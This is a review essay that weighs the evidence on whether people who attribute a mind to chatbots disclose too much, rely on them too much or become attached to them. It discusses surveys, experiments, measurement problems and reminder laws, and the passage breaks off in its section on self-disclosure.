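# Do people who see a mind in a chatbot disclose too much, rely on it too much or form unhealthy attachments to it? The evidence

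## What was predicted, and what would confirm it

Since at least 2021, researchers have predicted that people who attribute a mind to a chatbot such as ChatGPT will tell it too much about themselves, follow it when it is wrong and form unhealthy attachments to it. Attributing a mind to a chatbot means seeing it as able to reason and plan, or to feel and be conscious. This is one form of anthropomorphism, which means treating something that is not human as if it had human characteristics.

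Mind attribution is different from humanlike design, which is a property of the product, such as a name, an informal tone, warmth or a claim to have feelings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between how designers present a system and how people interpret it. Either can occur without the other. One user may see a plain chatbot as a friend, while another is unmoved by a chatbot with a name and a cheerful manner.

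### Where the worry came from

The history usually starts with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It picked keywords out of what a person typed and, in its best-known version, turned them into questions a psychotherapist might ask. Some users responded as though it understood them. This tendency is now called the ELIZA effect, which Freire and colleagues define as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. They also cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who argue that the impression of a real speaker fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with large language models, the systems trained on human text that run today's chatbots.

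Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, extended the argument from belief to harm. Their catalogue of risks, written at the AI laboratory DeepMind, includes two relevant causal arguments. The first, on over-reliance, starts from the claim that natural language is a particularly human way of communicating, so a program that uses it well comes to seem like a person. Users then infer that it has other human traits, such as empathy, a stable identity and rational judgement. They overestimate what it can do and act on its output where that is unsafe, for instance when they want psychotherapy. The second, on private information, is that users who take a chatbot to be humanlike trust it as they would a person. They reveal thoughts, opinions and emotions that someone could later use for surveillance or to build addictive products.

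Weidinger and colleagues appeal to "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people respond socially to something they know is a machine, so the prediction doesn't require users to believe that the chatbot is human. That makes it more plausible but also harder to define precisely, since a person might respond socially to a chatbot without ascribing any mental state to it.

The entry on private information also includes a rival explanation. People may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and belongs to no social circle, so they need not fear its judgement. Alison Darcy, who founded the mental health company Woebot, held that there is no stigma when no human is involved. If people confide because they think nobody is there, attributing a mind to the chatbot should make them disclose less. A chatbot can also steer a conversation towards private matters. In one invented example, a user asks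 what to cook and the chatbot responds by asking about the user's mood. Such steering could work whatever the user believes about the chatbot's mind.

The evidence behind the two entries was thin. Weidinger and colleagues labelled both risks "anticipated" and called research on human interaction with powerful language agents "sparse". Most chatbots and voice assistants then in use did not run on language models. Weidinger and colleagues cited a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar, in which people gave more credence to information from more humanlike chatbots, and a 2019 study by Ischen and others, in which people told a humanlike chatbot more than a machinelike one. As they summarise them, both studies compare amounts of trust or disclosure, but neither sets a level above which the amount is too great. They also cited design guidance from a Google research group, which warned that people who confuse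 an AI with a human being sometimes disclose too much or rely on the AI too much.

Three years later, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) expanded the prediction in *All Too Human?*. Both papers came from DeepMind and share an author, so they are hardly independent. The 2024 paper's researchers predicted that trust and emotional attachment would lead to a loss of privacy, over-reliance on a chatbot for emotional support or for medical, legal and financial advice, and exposure to manipulation, since a user who depends on a chatbot may defer to it and so to whoever controls it. They also predicted some less familiar harms, such as guilt at failing to meet the chatbot's supposed needs.

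Much of the support for these predictions comes from analogies with other technologies. People like and trust robots more when the robots have humanlike bodies. People who feel affinity with their voice assistant are reluctant to swap it for an equally capable one. In experiments in the 1990s, people applied norms of politeness to what they knew were computers. For chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues drew largely on studies of people who used Replika, a virtual companion app. Those users had chosen to use a companion, so they are a poor guide to everyone else. The analogies do not all support the predictions. The paper also cites work suggesting that humanlike robots in health care can make patients ashamed and so reluctant to share critical information.

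Akbulut and colleagues described the effects of humanlike AI as often benign and the larger social harms they foresaw as hypothetical. They asked for studies that measure behaviour, because people cannot report over-reliance they have not noticed, and for studies that follow users over time.

Much of the literature since then has restated the argument. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) lists over-reliance, delayed help-seeking and emotional dependency among the outcomes that ethicists have "argued" would follow. Freire and colleagues count twenty-one concerns in what they describe as a narrative and conceptual review. A long list of concerns shows that many people find the prediction credible, but it does not test the prediction.

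Some laws already rely on this prediction. Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on September 10, 2026, applies to companies that let children use companion chatbots. From July 2027, they must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, conscious or capable of emotion, or from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). China's interim rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, and Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of a related bill that the full effects of people turning to AI in place of human connection "are unknown".

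### Four claims in one prediction

In a single sentence the prediction sounds like one thing, true or false. It is really a chain of four claims:

1. Humanlike design raises mind attribution.
2. Mind attribution causes more disclosure, reliance or attachment.
3. The extra amount is harmful by a stated standard.
4. This happens in ordinary use often enough to matter.

The standard in claim 3 differs from harm to harm. Self-disclosure means telling a chatbot personal information. It becomes over-disclosure when people share more than they would endorse if they knew who could see the information and what could follow. Reliance means acting on what a chatbot says, which is usually the purpose of using one. It becomes over-reliance when people follow the chatbot even though it is wrong. Attachment is an emotional bond and is not in itself a disorder. The corresponding harm is emotional dependence,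 which means needing the chatbot to cope, with loss of control, distress without it or damage to the rest of life.

A study can support one claim without testing the next. Suppose Ruth, who has just moved to a city where she knows nobody, joins a study that randomly assigns half the participants to a chatbot with a name, a warm tone and a habit of asking how they are. The other half get the same underlying model with a flat, impersonal style. Ruth gets the warm version and afterwards rates it as fairly able to understand and to care. On average, her half of the sample gives higher ratings than the other half. That supports the claim that humanlike design raises mind attribution, and many studies could stop there.

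Ruth also typed a good deal about a quarrel with her brother and the antidepressant she takes. If her half disclosed more on average, the chatbot's design caused the difference. Her belief in a caring listener may not have, since the warm chatbot also asked more questions. We also don't know yet whether she said too much. She may have wanted to find out whether the drug mixes with alcohol, and she might type every word again after reading the company's privacy policy. Even if she would regret it, she is one participant in a study that paid her to chat for twenty minutes, and at home she may use a chatbot only for spreadsheet formulas.

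The harm can also be real even if seeing a mind in a chatbot doesn't cause it. If people tell chatbots too much because doing so is convenient and carries no risk of gossip, then over-disclosure is a problem but the prediction about minds is still wrong. Making chatbots less humanlike would then do little to reduce over-disclosure.

### What each kind of study can show

The cheapest evidence comes from one-off surveys, in which researchers ask people once about their chatbot use, beliefs and feelings. If the sample resembles the population, a survey can show how common a belief or habit is. It can also yield a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. A positive correlation between mind attribution and attachment fits the prediction, but it also fits several other explanations.

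A short experiment randomly assigns people to conditions and usually lasts one session. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the condition, within the limits of random error. This method works well for studying over-reliance because the experimenter knows the right answer, can make the chatbot give a wrong one, and can count how many people follow it. It is poorly suited to studying attachment, since few people become attached to a chatbot in twenty minutes.

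Randomised trials that run for weeks give habits and bonds time to form and novelty time to wear off. Researchers assign the chatbots at random, but participants usually decide how much to use them. Comparing heavy users with light users, even in a rigorous trial, therefore can't identify a cause any better than a survey can.

Usage records are logs of real conversations. Companies may analyse their own logs, researchers may publish logs as datasets, and users may donate theirs. These records are the best evidence of what people do outside studies, and therefore of how often they do it. They seldom show what the user believed about the chatbot's mind or whether the user later regretted the conversation. People who donate their logs may also differ from those who don't.

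Later sections often report effect sizes and confidence intervals. An effect size states how large a difference is. The most common one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group when *d* is 0.2, and above about 69% when it is 0.5. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. When a study finds no statistically significant effect, a narrow interval around zero is evidence that any effect is small, while a wide one leaves open whether there is a larger effect.

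### Mediation analysis and its limits

The claim that mind attribution causes the behaviour is the hardest of the four to test, because researchers can assign a chatbot to a person but cannot simply assign a belief. Many therefore turn to mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through a third variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. In the case of Ruth's study, *X* is the design (warm or flat), *M* is mind attribution and *Y* is the amount of disclosure. The analyst fits two equations:

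*M* = *aX* + error

*Y* = *c′X* + *bM* + error

Here *a* is the effect of the design on mind attribution, and *b* is the link between mind attribution and disclosure among people who were given the same design. The product *ab* is the indirect effect, the part of the design's total effect on disclosure that supposedly runs through mind attribution. The direct effect, *c′*, is the rest.

Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot design, so *a* and the total effect can be read as causal. That reading isn't justified for *b*, because mind attribution was not randomly assigned. Among people who talked to the same warm chatbot, those who saw more of a mind in it may differ from the rest in other ways that affect how much they disclose.

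In an invented example, the warm design raises mind attribution by 0.6 units and disclosure by 0.3 units. The design raises disclosure only because the warm chatbot asks more questions, and mind attribution has no effect on disclosure. People also differ in how much they want company, and each extra unit of this wish adds one unit to both mind attribution and disclosure. If the wish accounts for half of the variation in mind attribution among people who met the same chatbot, the second equation will give *b* as 0.5. The estimated indirect effect will then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the whole effect of the design, and the estimated direct effect will be zero. The researchers would wrongly report that mind attribution fully explains why the warm chatbot drew out more, when the extra questions caused the whole difference.

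Wanting company could plausibly be such a common cause. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had been made more aware of their loneliness saw robots as more humanlike, and other work in which persistently lonely people sought out virtual companions. Analysts can measure loneliness and adjust for it, but the adjustment is only as good as the measure, and it doesn't account for common causes that nobody measured.

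Confiding in a chatbot could also lead people to see a mind in it, which would produce the same figures. Someone who has just told a chatbot about a divorce may come to see it as understanding, partly because most people would find it odd to have confided in something without a mind. If researchers ask about the chatbot's mind only after the conversation, they cannot distinguish this from the predicted effect. Asking beforehand helps establish which came first, but a wish for company could still lead to both.

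A better test would vary the belief itself. Researchers could keep the chatbot's output the same and randomly assign what participants are told about it beforehand, for instance that it may have feelings or that it merely predicts text. Even then, the description might change more than one belief. People who are told that a chatbot may have feelings may also conclude that it is smarter, or that it will keep a secret.

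## What it means to attribute a mind to a chatbot

Someone who attributes a mind to a chatbot may think that it knows what they meant, wants to help them or feels sorry for them. Other people can't observe this belief or impression directly, and much of the behaviour towards chatbots that seems to reflect it may have other causes.

### Thanks, role-play and "it understands me"

Suppose Daniel thanks ChatGPT whenever it fixes a spreadsheet formula, but tells a colleague who asks about it that ChatGPT feels nothing. Experiments in the 1990s found that people are polite even to machines they know are computers, so his thanks are weak evidence that he sees a mind in it.

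His denial isn't conclusive either. Banks and Li (2026), in *Lexical Indicators of Mind Perception in Human-AI Companionship*, distinguish the automatic perception of a mind from what people say about it, which is more deliberate and follows social norms. Daniel may have an impression that he would be embarrassed to admit. To avoid relying on self-reports, Banks and Li searched Reddit discussions of AI companions for words that tend to signal mind perception. But researchers should be slow to overrule a denial. If thanking a chatbot proved that Daniel believed what he denies believing, nothing he said could count against the prediction. A fairer test is to look for behaviour that makes little sense unless the person ascribes a mental state to the chatbot. Daniel thanks the chatbot out of politeness, but someone who stays up late so that a companion chatbot won't be lonely is acting on a feeling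 they ascribe to it.

Some researchers measure the considered belief and the automatic response separately, as "mindful" and "mindless" anthropomorphism. In a small experiment, *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), personifying the chatbot had no detectable effect on mindful anthropomorphism. It did predict mindless anthropomorphism, but the effect was not significant within either of the chatbot's two persuasion styles.

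Role-play doesn't necessarily involve attributing a mind to the chatbot. A user who tells a chatbot to be a jealous pirate, and then begs its forgiveness, attributes jealousy to the pirate, much as a reader does to a character in a novel. The user attributes a mind to the chatbot only if they think the chatbot itself is jealous. This distinction may be harder to maintain with a companion app, because the app always stays in character. Freire and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Jonathan Birch that developers could regularly prompt users to change the chatbot's personality traits, as players do in role-playing video games, so that it remains obvious that the character is invented.

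The phrase "it understands me" is the hardest to interpret. A user may mean only that the answers fit the question, which describes the chatbot's performance. She may mean that it grasps what she is getting at, which ascribes some intelligence. Or she may mean that it knows what her grief is like, which ascribes feeling. Questionnaires rarely separate these meanings. *Watching AI Think* (2026) uses an empathy scale that puts "The chatbot understood my needs" in the same subscale as "I trusted the chatbot". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses agreement that the AI "really understands me" as one of seven measures of attachment and the relationship. If a measure of perceived mind includes an item about trust or closeness, it will correlate with trust or closeness whatever people think about minds, so that correlation cannot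 by itself show that attributing a mind causes trust or attachment.

### Intelligence and experience

Many questionnaires on mind attribution derive from work by the psychologists Gray and colleagues, who found that people judge minds along two dimensions. The first is intelligence, which researchers usually call agency, the capacity to remember, plan, communicate, judge and control oneself. The second is experience, the capacity for feelings such as pain, joy, fear or hunger. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recount that people attribute moderate intelligence and little experience to a robot, the reverse to a dog, and plenty of both to a typical human.

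Researchers ask people how far they agree with statements about these capacities. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), the intelligence items include "My AI companion remembers things" and "My AI companion is capable of thinking", and the experience items include "My AI companion experiences joy" and "My AI companion is capable of feeling hungry". A person's score for each set is the average of their answers.

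People typically rate AI systems as fairly intelligent but almost without feeling. Banks and Li recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Before talking to a chatbot, these people rated AI in general at an average of 4.24 out of 7 for intelligence and 2.31 for experience, meaning the capacity to feel. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 American adults without expertise in computing rated language models on 40 capacities. The averages were 4.60 out of 7 for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones such as feeling tired.

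Chen and colleagues derived their three groups from the ratings using factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together. Their emotional group included "having thoughts", "holding beliefs" and "having intentions", which seem closer to planning than to feeling pain. "Reasoning about things" fell in the cognitive group. Evidently many people readily say that a chatbot reasons but hesitate to say that it has thoughts. A score for perceived intelligence therefore depends on which words the researchers chose.

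The two dimensions also suggest different risks. Seeing intelligence in a chatbot would most naturally lead to over-reliance, and seeing a capacity to feel would most naturally lead to attachment. Banks and Li found tentative evidence of a similar split. People who already credited AI with intelligence were more likely to think that a companion chatbot could inspire or improve them, while those who credited it with experience were more likely to feel in step with the chatbot. This was an after-the-fact analysis of a small sample, but it is a reason to treat the dimensions separately. Many studies combine them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lists experience, agency, consciousness and general human likeness as measures of how much people anthropomorphise AI, so a reported finding about anthropomorphism could be based on any of them.

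### What 1,100 people reported about GPT-4o

The largest survey here found much higher figures. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Indonesia. Between August and October 2024, each participant chatted in their own language for about four minutes with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, about everyday topics such as food. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions.

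Participants rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales. If the top two points count as attribution, 68% rated it humanlike, 75% conscious, 78% empathetic and 90% intelligent.

The researchers also asked participants open questions about what had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well the chatbot understood their perspective and 23% how fast it replied. Only 9% mentioned intelligence, and fewer than 0.5% (at most five people) mentioned consciousness.

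Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people judge human likeness by how a chatbot converses, and that rating scales may prompt them to endorse traits they would not otherwise have considered. That is plausible, but the answers to the open questions can't establish it, because participants were giving reasons for their judgements. A participant who thought GPT-4o was conscious might cite the flow of the conversation and never mention consciousness. The result also depends on what counts as mental. A quarter of participants mentioned understanding, which could be a comment on the quality of the answers or an ordinary way of attributing a mind.

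Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sorted the answers under 38 labels. Two of the researchers who labelled a test set of 100 participants' answers often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 32% is therefore approximate. But the gap between 75% and 0.5% is too wide for labelling errors to explain, especially as "conscious" is an easy word to spot.

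Even so, 75% is a poor estimate of how many people believe that GPT-4o has an inner life. Chen and colleagues' participants gave an average rating of 1.75 out of 7 to the group of capacities that includes self-awareness. Banks and Li's participants rated a companion chatbot at 2.29 for experience after a fifteen-minute conversation, so a recent chat doesn't by itself produce high ratings. Culture may account for part of the difference. Ratings of human likeness averaged 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The word "conscious" may account for more, because it can mean attentive, or aware of what the other person has just said. A high rating in that sense is reasonable after four minutes of relevant replies about cooking. People can give quite different answers when they explain themselves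 at length. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, 66% of participants stressed in open answers that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy.

The reported share of people who attribute consciousness to a chatbot can also depend on the cut-off. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 123 South Koreans how likely it was that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness. On a five-point scale, more than 90% chose a point above the lowest, but only 46% chose one of the top two. A different cut-off could also change the finding, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that most Americans attribute "some degree" of conscious experience to ChatGPT.

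A more careful questionnaire would separate how a chatbot seems from what people think it is. *Neural steering vectors* does this, with one item on how conscious AI assistants seem during a conversation and another on whether they are "actually conscious or sentient in a fundamental sense". A person can give a high answer to the first and a low answer to the second without contradiction. A single item called "conscious" might record either. Such an item is still useful for comparing groups within one study, since both groups read the same word, but it is much less useful for estimating how many people believe chatbots are conscious.

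### Presenting chatbots as companions

Chen and colleagues used their list of 40 capacities in an experiment. They randomly assigned participants to watch no video or one of three videos, which presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Each video was under five minutes long, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how the models learn from data.

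Only the companion video changed how much of a mind people attributed to language models. It raised cognitive attributions to 5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional attributions to 2.15, against 1.62. Physiological attributions stayed at the bottom of the scale, at 1.14 against 1.12. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, which suggests that viewers weren't simply repeating what it had told them. Nine months later, the researchers found the same pattern in a new sample of 604 people, using ten of the items. The shift was modest, and people who had watched the companion video still placed language models near the low end for feeling.

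The second study comes close to testing the prediction directly, because it changed people's beliefs while keeping the chatbot's output the same. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions using prewritten responses, half of them wrong, from an invented system called Theta. Those who had seen the companion video gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who had seen no video. The intervals extend about five percentage points either way, so a small effect is possible, but these results don't suggest that seeing more of a mind made people more deferential. In the first study, the companion group reported less trust in the models' outputs than the tool group (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

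The machine video had a different effect. People who had watched it followed Theta's consistent responses 87% of the time but those that contradicted themselves only 57% of the time, a larger drop than in the group that saw no video. Yet in the first study, the machine video had not reduced the mental capacities that people attributed to language models. It may have made people more alert to errors without changing their view of the chatbot's mind.

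### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some lawmakers have tried to limit attachment by requiring reminders. Freire and colleagues report that New York requires operators of AI companions to notify users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours during continuing use. California requires recurring notices for minors.

Telling users that a chatbot isn't human is different from telling them that it has no mind. A user can accept that her companion chatbot is software and still think that it is fond of her. All of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants knew that they were talking to a chatbot, and most still rated it conscious. The survey had no comparison group of people who didn't know, so we can't tell whether knowing lowered the ratings.

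Banks and Li tested the stronger message. Their 46 participants had a fifteen-minute conversation with "Jackie", a character on the companion app Replika. Beforehand, half read that Jackie simulated social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it", and half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion". Ratings of experience then fell by 0.22 points in the first group and rose by 0.11 in the second. Ratings of intelligence rose in both, by 0.22 and 0.52. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 36 people provided usable data, so the study could have missed a real difference. By a rough calculation, the result for experience (*d* = 0.43) is compatible with anything from a large effect in the expected direction to a small one in the opposite direction. No group read a neutral description, so the study also couldn't show whether denying a mind lowers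 attributions or affirming one raises them.

Chen and colleagues did have a neutral comparison, a group that watched no video, and the machine video didn't lower attributions below that group's level. Attributions of feelings were already so low in the no-video group that they could hardly have fallen further, but attributions of cognitive capacities could have fallen a lot.

Explaining how the technology works may not reduce these attributions either. Freire and colleagues describe week-long programming workshops on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, after which students saw it as more intelligent and felt closer to it, while its perceived human likeness did not significantly decrease. Kang and colleagues' participants who knew more about language models thought consciousness in Claude somewhat more likely (a correlation of 0.34). Poor performance did lower attributions. In Chen and colleagues'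 second study, people who had watched the companion video and then worked with Theta's unreliable responses rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who hadn't yet used those responses.

Reminders could also do harm, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder might encourage disclosure and, through it, attachment. A reminder could also make isolated people lonelier by telling them that their one source of support isn't a person. The researchers fear that in extreme cases reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and cite the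 last message of a young person who wrote of wanting to join a chatbot. These concerns draw on related research and a single death, so they are reasons for caution but don't show how often reminders harm anyone. The researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how to phrase them (Michigan State University, 2026).

People do seem to feel less close in a conversation when they know their partner is a machine. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which AI could create more emotional closeness than humans did in deep conversations, provided that participants took it for a person. But learning this for the first time is different from being reminded every three hours. In Banks and Li's experiment, people who had read the mindless description felt less in step with Jackie, and Banks and Li suggest that constant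 reminders could deprive some users of support they value. Only two of their participants regularly used an AI companion, so the experiment can't show how reminders affect an established bond.

### Which features raise which attributions

There is good evidence that humanlike design raises mind attribution when the measure is a general rating of human likeness. But most experiments change several features at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused the effect. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Araujo in which a chatbot with informal language, a human name and interpersonal cues seemed more humanlike than a machinelike one, but the study did not test the cues separately. Single features have less consistent effects. Park and colleagues found that expressions of empathy increased perceived human likeness when the chatbot was presented as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name.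 Cohn and colleagues found no overall increase when a system referred to itself as "I" instead of "the system".

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second study, an experiment with 2,400 people, gives the best estimate of how much a chatbot's design affects these perceptions. A chatbot with a name, emojis, an informal tone, warmth and follow-up questions scored 0.39 points higher than a plain one on the five-point humanlike scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52), a *d* of about 0.3. It did not score significantly higher on intelligence, competence or consciousness. Both versions ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so a greater contrast between them might have produced a larger increase.

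Perceived consciousness seems to depend on other features. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom studied its causes directly. The most detailed evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who had each participant rate how conscious Claude 3 Opus seemed in 99 passages. Three of the researchers had scored the passages for eight features. When they analysed each participant's ratings separately, the features predicted the ratings of 82 of the 123 people better than chance. Passages in which Claude reflected on itself got higher ratings from 39 of them, and passages in which it expressed its own emotions did so from 35. Displays of knowledge lowered the ratings of 39. Fluent language raised the ratings of one cluster of participants and lowered those of another.

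Kang and colleagues scored these features in existing passages and didn't vary them one at a time, so the self-reflective passages may have differed in other ways, such as by discussing consciousness outright. The pattern is still relevant to Adam's Law, the California statute that restricts claims of sentience and emotion in companion chatbots for children. Such claims are closely related to the features that went with higher ratings of consciousness, at least among adults. A name and a cheerful tone make a chatbot seem more humanlike, but there is little evidence that they make people think it is conscious.

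## Over-disclosure: does seeing a mind make people tell a chatbot more?

Self-disclosure ranges from mentioning a birthday to describing a childhood trauma. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023) distinguishes its breadth (the range of subjects a person talks about) from its depth (how intimate the information is). Researchers can measure both, but they can't tell from either whether someone has said too much, because a long and intimate account may be what the person wanted to give.

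### When disclosure is excessive

Disclosure might count as excessive if the person later regrets it, didn't know who could read it, or shared more than the task needed.

Suppose Amina has had blood in her urine for three days. She asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor, and gives her age, her symptoms and the drugs she takes. These details are sensitive, but good advice depends on them, so she has shared no more than the task needs. She may not know whether the company's staff can read the conversation, but if she would ask the same question after finding out, her ignorance didn't affect what she shared. If she had also typed her full name and her employer's name, she would have shared more than the task needs, and she might well have left them out if she had known that the company stored the conversation.

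Peter tells a chatbot that he once stole money from his sister. He wants no advice, and he feels better afterwards. He confides in it because it is only a machine, so he assumes no person will know. The task standard works badly here because everything he wrote was excessive unless confessing counts as his task, in which case none of it was. Regret isn't a reliable test either, since he may never feel any if he doesn't find out that an employee read the conversation. But if people can read what he wrote, he has shared something he would have kept to himself had he known.

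Both cases support defining over-disclosure as disclosing more than the person would endorse if fully informed. Because this standard depends on the person, two people can type the same sentence and only one of them over-discloses. Regret is the easiest evidence to collect, but it misses people who never learn who read their words and includes people who are sorry for some other reason, such as bad advice.

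Peter's case fits poorly with the prediction, because he over-discloses without seeing a mind in the chatbot. He reasonably thinks that the chatbot has no mind, but wrongly concludes from this that nobody can see what he tells it.

### The friend hypothesis and the machine hypothesis

People may tell a chatbot more when they see a mind in it, because it seems to understand and care (the friend hypothesis), or when they see no mind in it, because a machine can't judge them (the machine hypothesis).

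It is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people disclose more or less. Stock and colleagues describe a model by Omarzu in which people weigh the possible benefits of disclosing, such as relief or closeness, against the risks, such as rejection or embarrassment. A listener with a mind could raise both, since anyone who can sympathise can also disapprove. The balance may depend on the subject, because someone admitting to a drug habit has much more to fear from disapproval than someone describing a good holiday.

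*Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024) summarises a 2016 study by Pickard and others that fits this account. People more readily gave negative and sensitive information to an animated interviewer, and positive, less threatening information to a human. There was no significant difference for mildly sensitive subjects.

Some disclosure may have little to do with either hypothesis. *Personally speaking* reports strong evidence that people disclose personal information even to a task-oriented assistant.

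### Virtual interviewers and supposed chatbots

The machine hypothesis is older than today's chatbots. *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, cites a 1996 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which people disclosed more on computer forms than in traditional assessments. The difference was largest for illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. The researchers wanted to know whether people would also disclose more to a computer that, unlike a form, had a humanlike face and manner.

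The experimenters recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health interview with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who asked about sleep and other symptoms, nodded and said she was sorry to hear bad news. They told half the participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the other half that she was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether a program or a human operator really controlled her.

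People who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of being judged (average score 16.5 against 18.6) and scored lower on a measure of trying to look good (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a human was really in control made no significant difference to either score. The paper gives the effect on fear as *d* = 0.75, but the value calculated from its test statistic is nearer 0.4, about the same size as the effect on trying to look good. The researchers also dropped more than a third of the participants, including those who hadn't believed what the experimenters told them. Dropping people for that reason can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

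The result is decent evidence that people relax when they think nobody is watching. It is weaker evidence about the effect of seeing a mind, because both groups met the same humanlike character. The groups differed in whether they expected a stranger to be listening, and people who didn't could still have seen something of a mind in the software. Gratch and colleagues also point out that they measured only how inclined participants said they were to disclose. But in the journal version, led by Lucas, people did answer more honestly and openly when they thought they were talking only to a computer, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*.

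Some participants were told that no human was listening when a human operator was in fact controlling the character they were talking to. They were in Peter's position, though the researchers explained the study to them afterwards.

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) studied what people gain from disclosing by randomly assigning them to talk about their feelings or about facts, with a partner presented as either a chatbot or a person. *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, an article by one of the three in Public Health Post, describes the design. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that, among the 98 participants, those who disclosed to the supposed chatbot gained as much emotionally and psychologically as those who disclosed to a person. Talking about feelings did more good than talking about facts. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference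 between partners. It also measured benefits, which are weak evidence of how much people revealed. But those benefits are a reason not to treat every extra disclosure as harmful.

A larger experiment, *Digital confessions*, compared how intimately 286 people disclosed to a human or a chatbot that showed either high or low empathy. They reported equally intimate disclosure to both. They feared judgement less from the chatbot, as the machine hypothesis predicts, but trusted the human more, as the friend hypothesis would suggest, and the two effects may have cancelled out. How anonymous people felt was the only variable that directly predicted intimacy. The experiment didn't randomly assign that feeling, so it may not have caused the disclosure, but it concerns who will know rather than whether the listener has a mind.

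At least one later study points the other way. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people disclosed more to a chatbot when researchers introduced it as human, even when they knew it wasn't. That would fit the "mindless" social responses in the original prediction. But the study had only 22 participants, so it is weak evidence until someone repeats it with more people.

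### Humanlike faces and humanlike conversation

In most experiments on disclosure, all the users know they are dealing with a chatbot, and the researchers vary its design. Chen, Li and Ham had 248 people in China watch one of four videos in which someone with insomnia asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot's picture was either a cartoon human or a robot, and its writing style was either humanlike or mechanical. Viewers imagined themselves in the conversation and then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they would be to tell the chatbot ten kinds of things, such as their taste in music, their health and the length of their longest relationship.

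People said they were more willing to disclose with the humanlike style (5.22) than with the mechanical style (4.26). By a rough calculation, that is a *d* of about 0.76, the largest effect of humanlike design on disclosure in this section. The picture had no significant effect on its own, but style had a larger effect with the human picture (1.31 points) than with the robot picture (0.61). Willingness was lowest (4.05) with the human picture and mechanical style, perhaps because the picture led people to expect something friendlier.

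There are two reasons to discount the size of this effect. First, the viewers only said what they would disclose, which may differ from what they would actually tell a chatbot. Second, the mechanical chatbot was unpleasant to talk to. When the user mentioned feeling upset, it told them to enter a question, gave advice in clipped phrases and ended by announcing that the conversation was closed. The humanlike one asked what was wrong and promised tailored advice. People might prefer to confide in the humanlike chatbot because it seems more competent or less rude, whatever they think about its mind.

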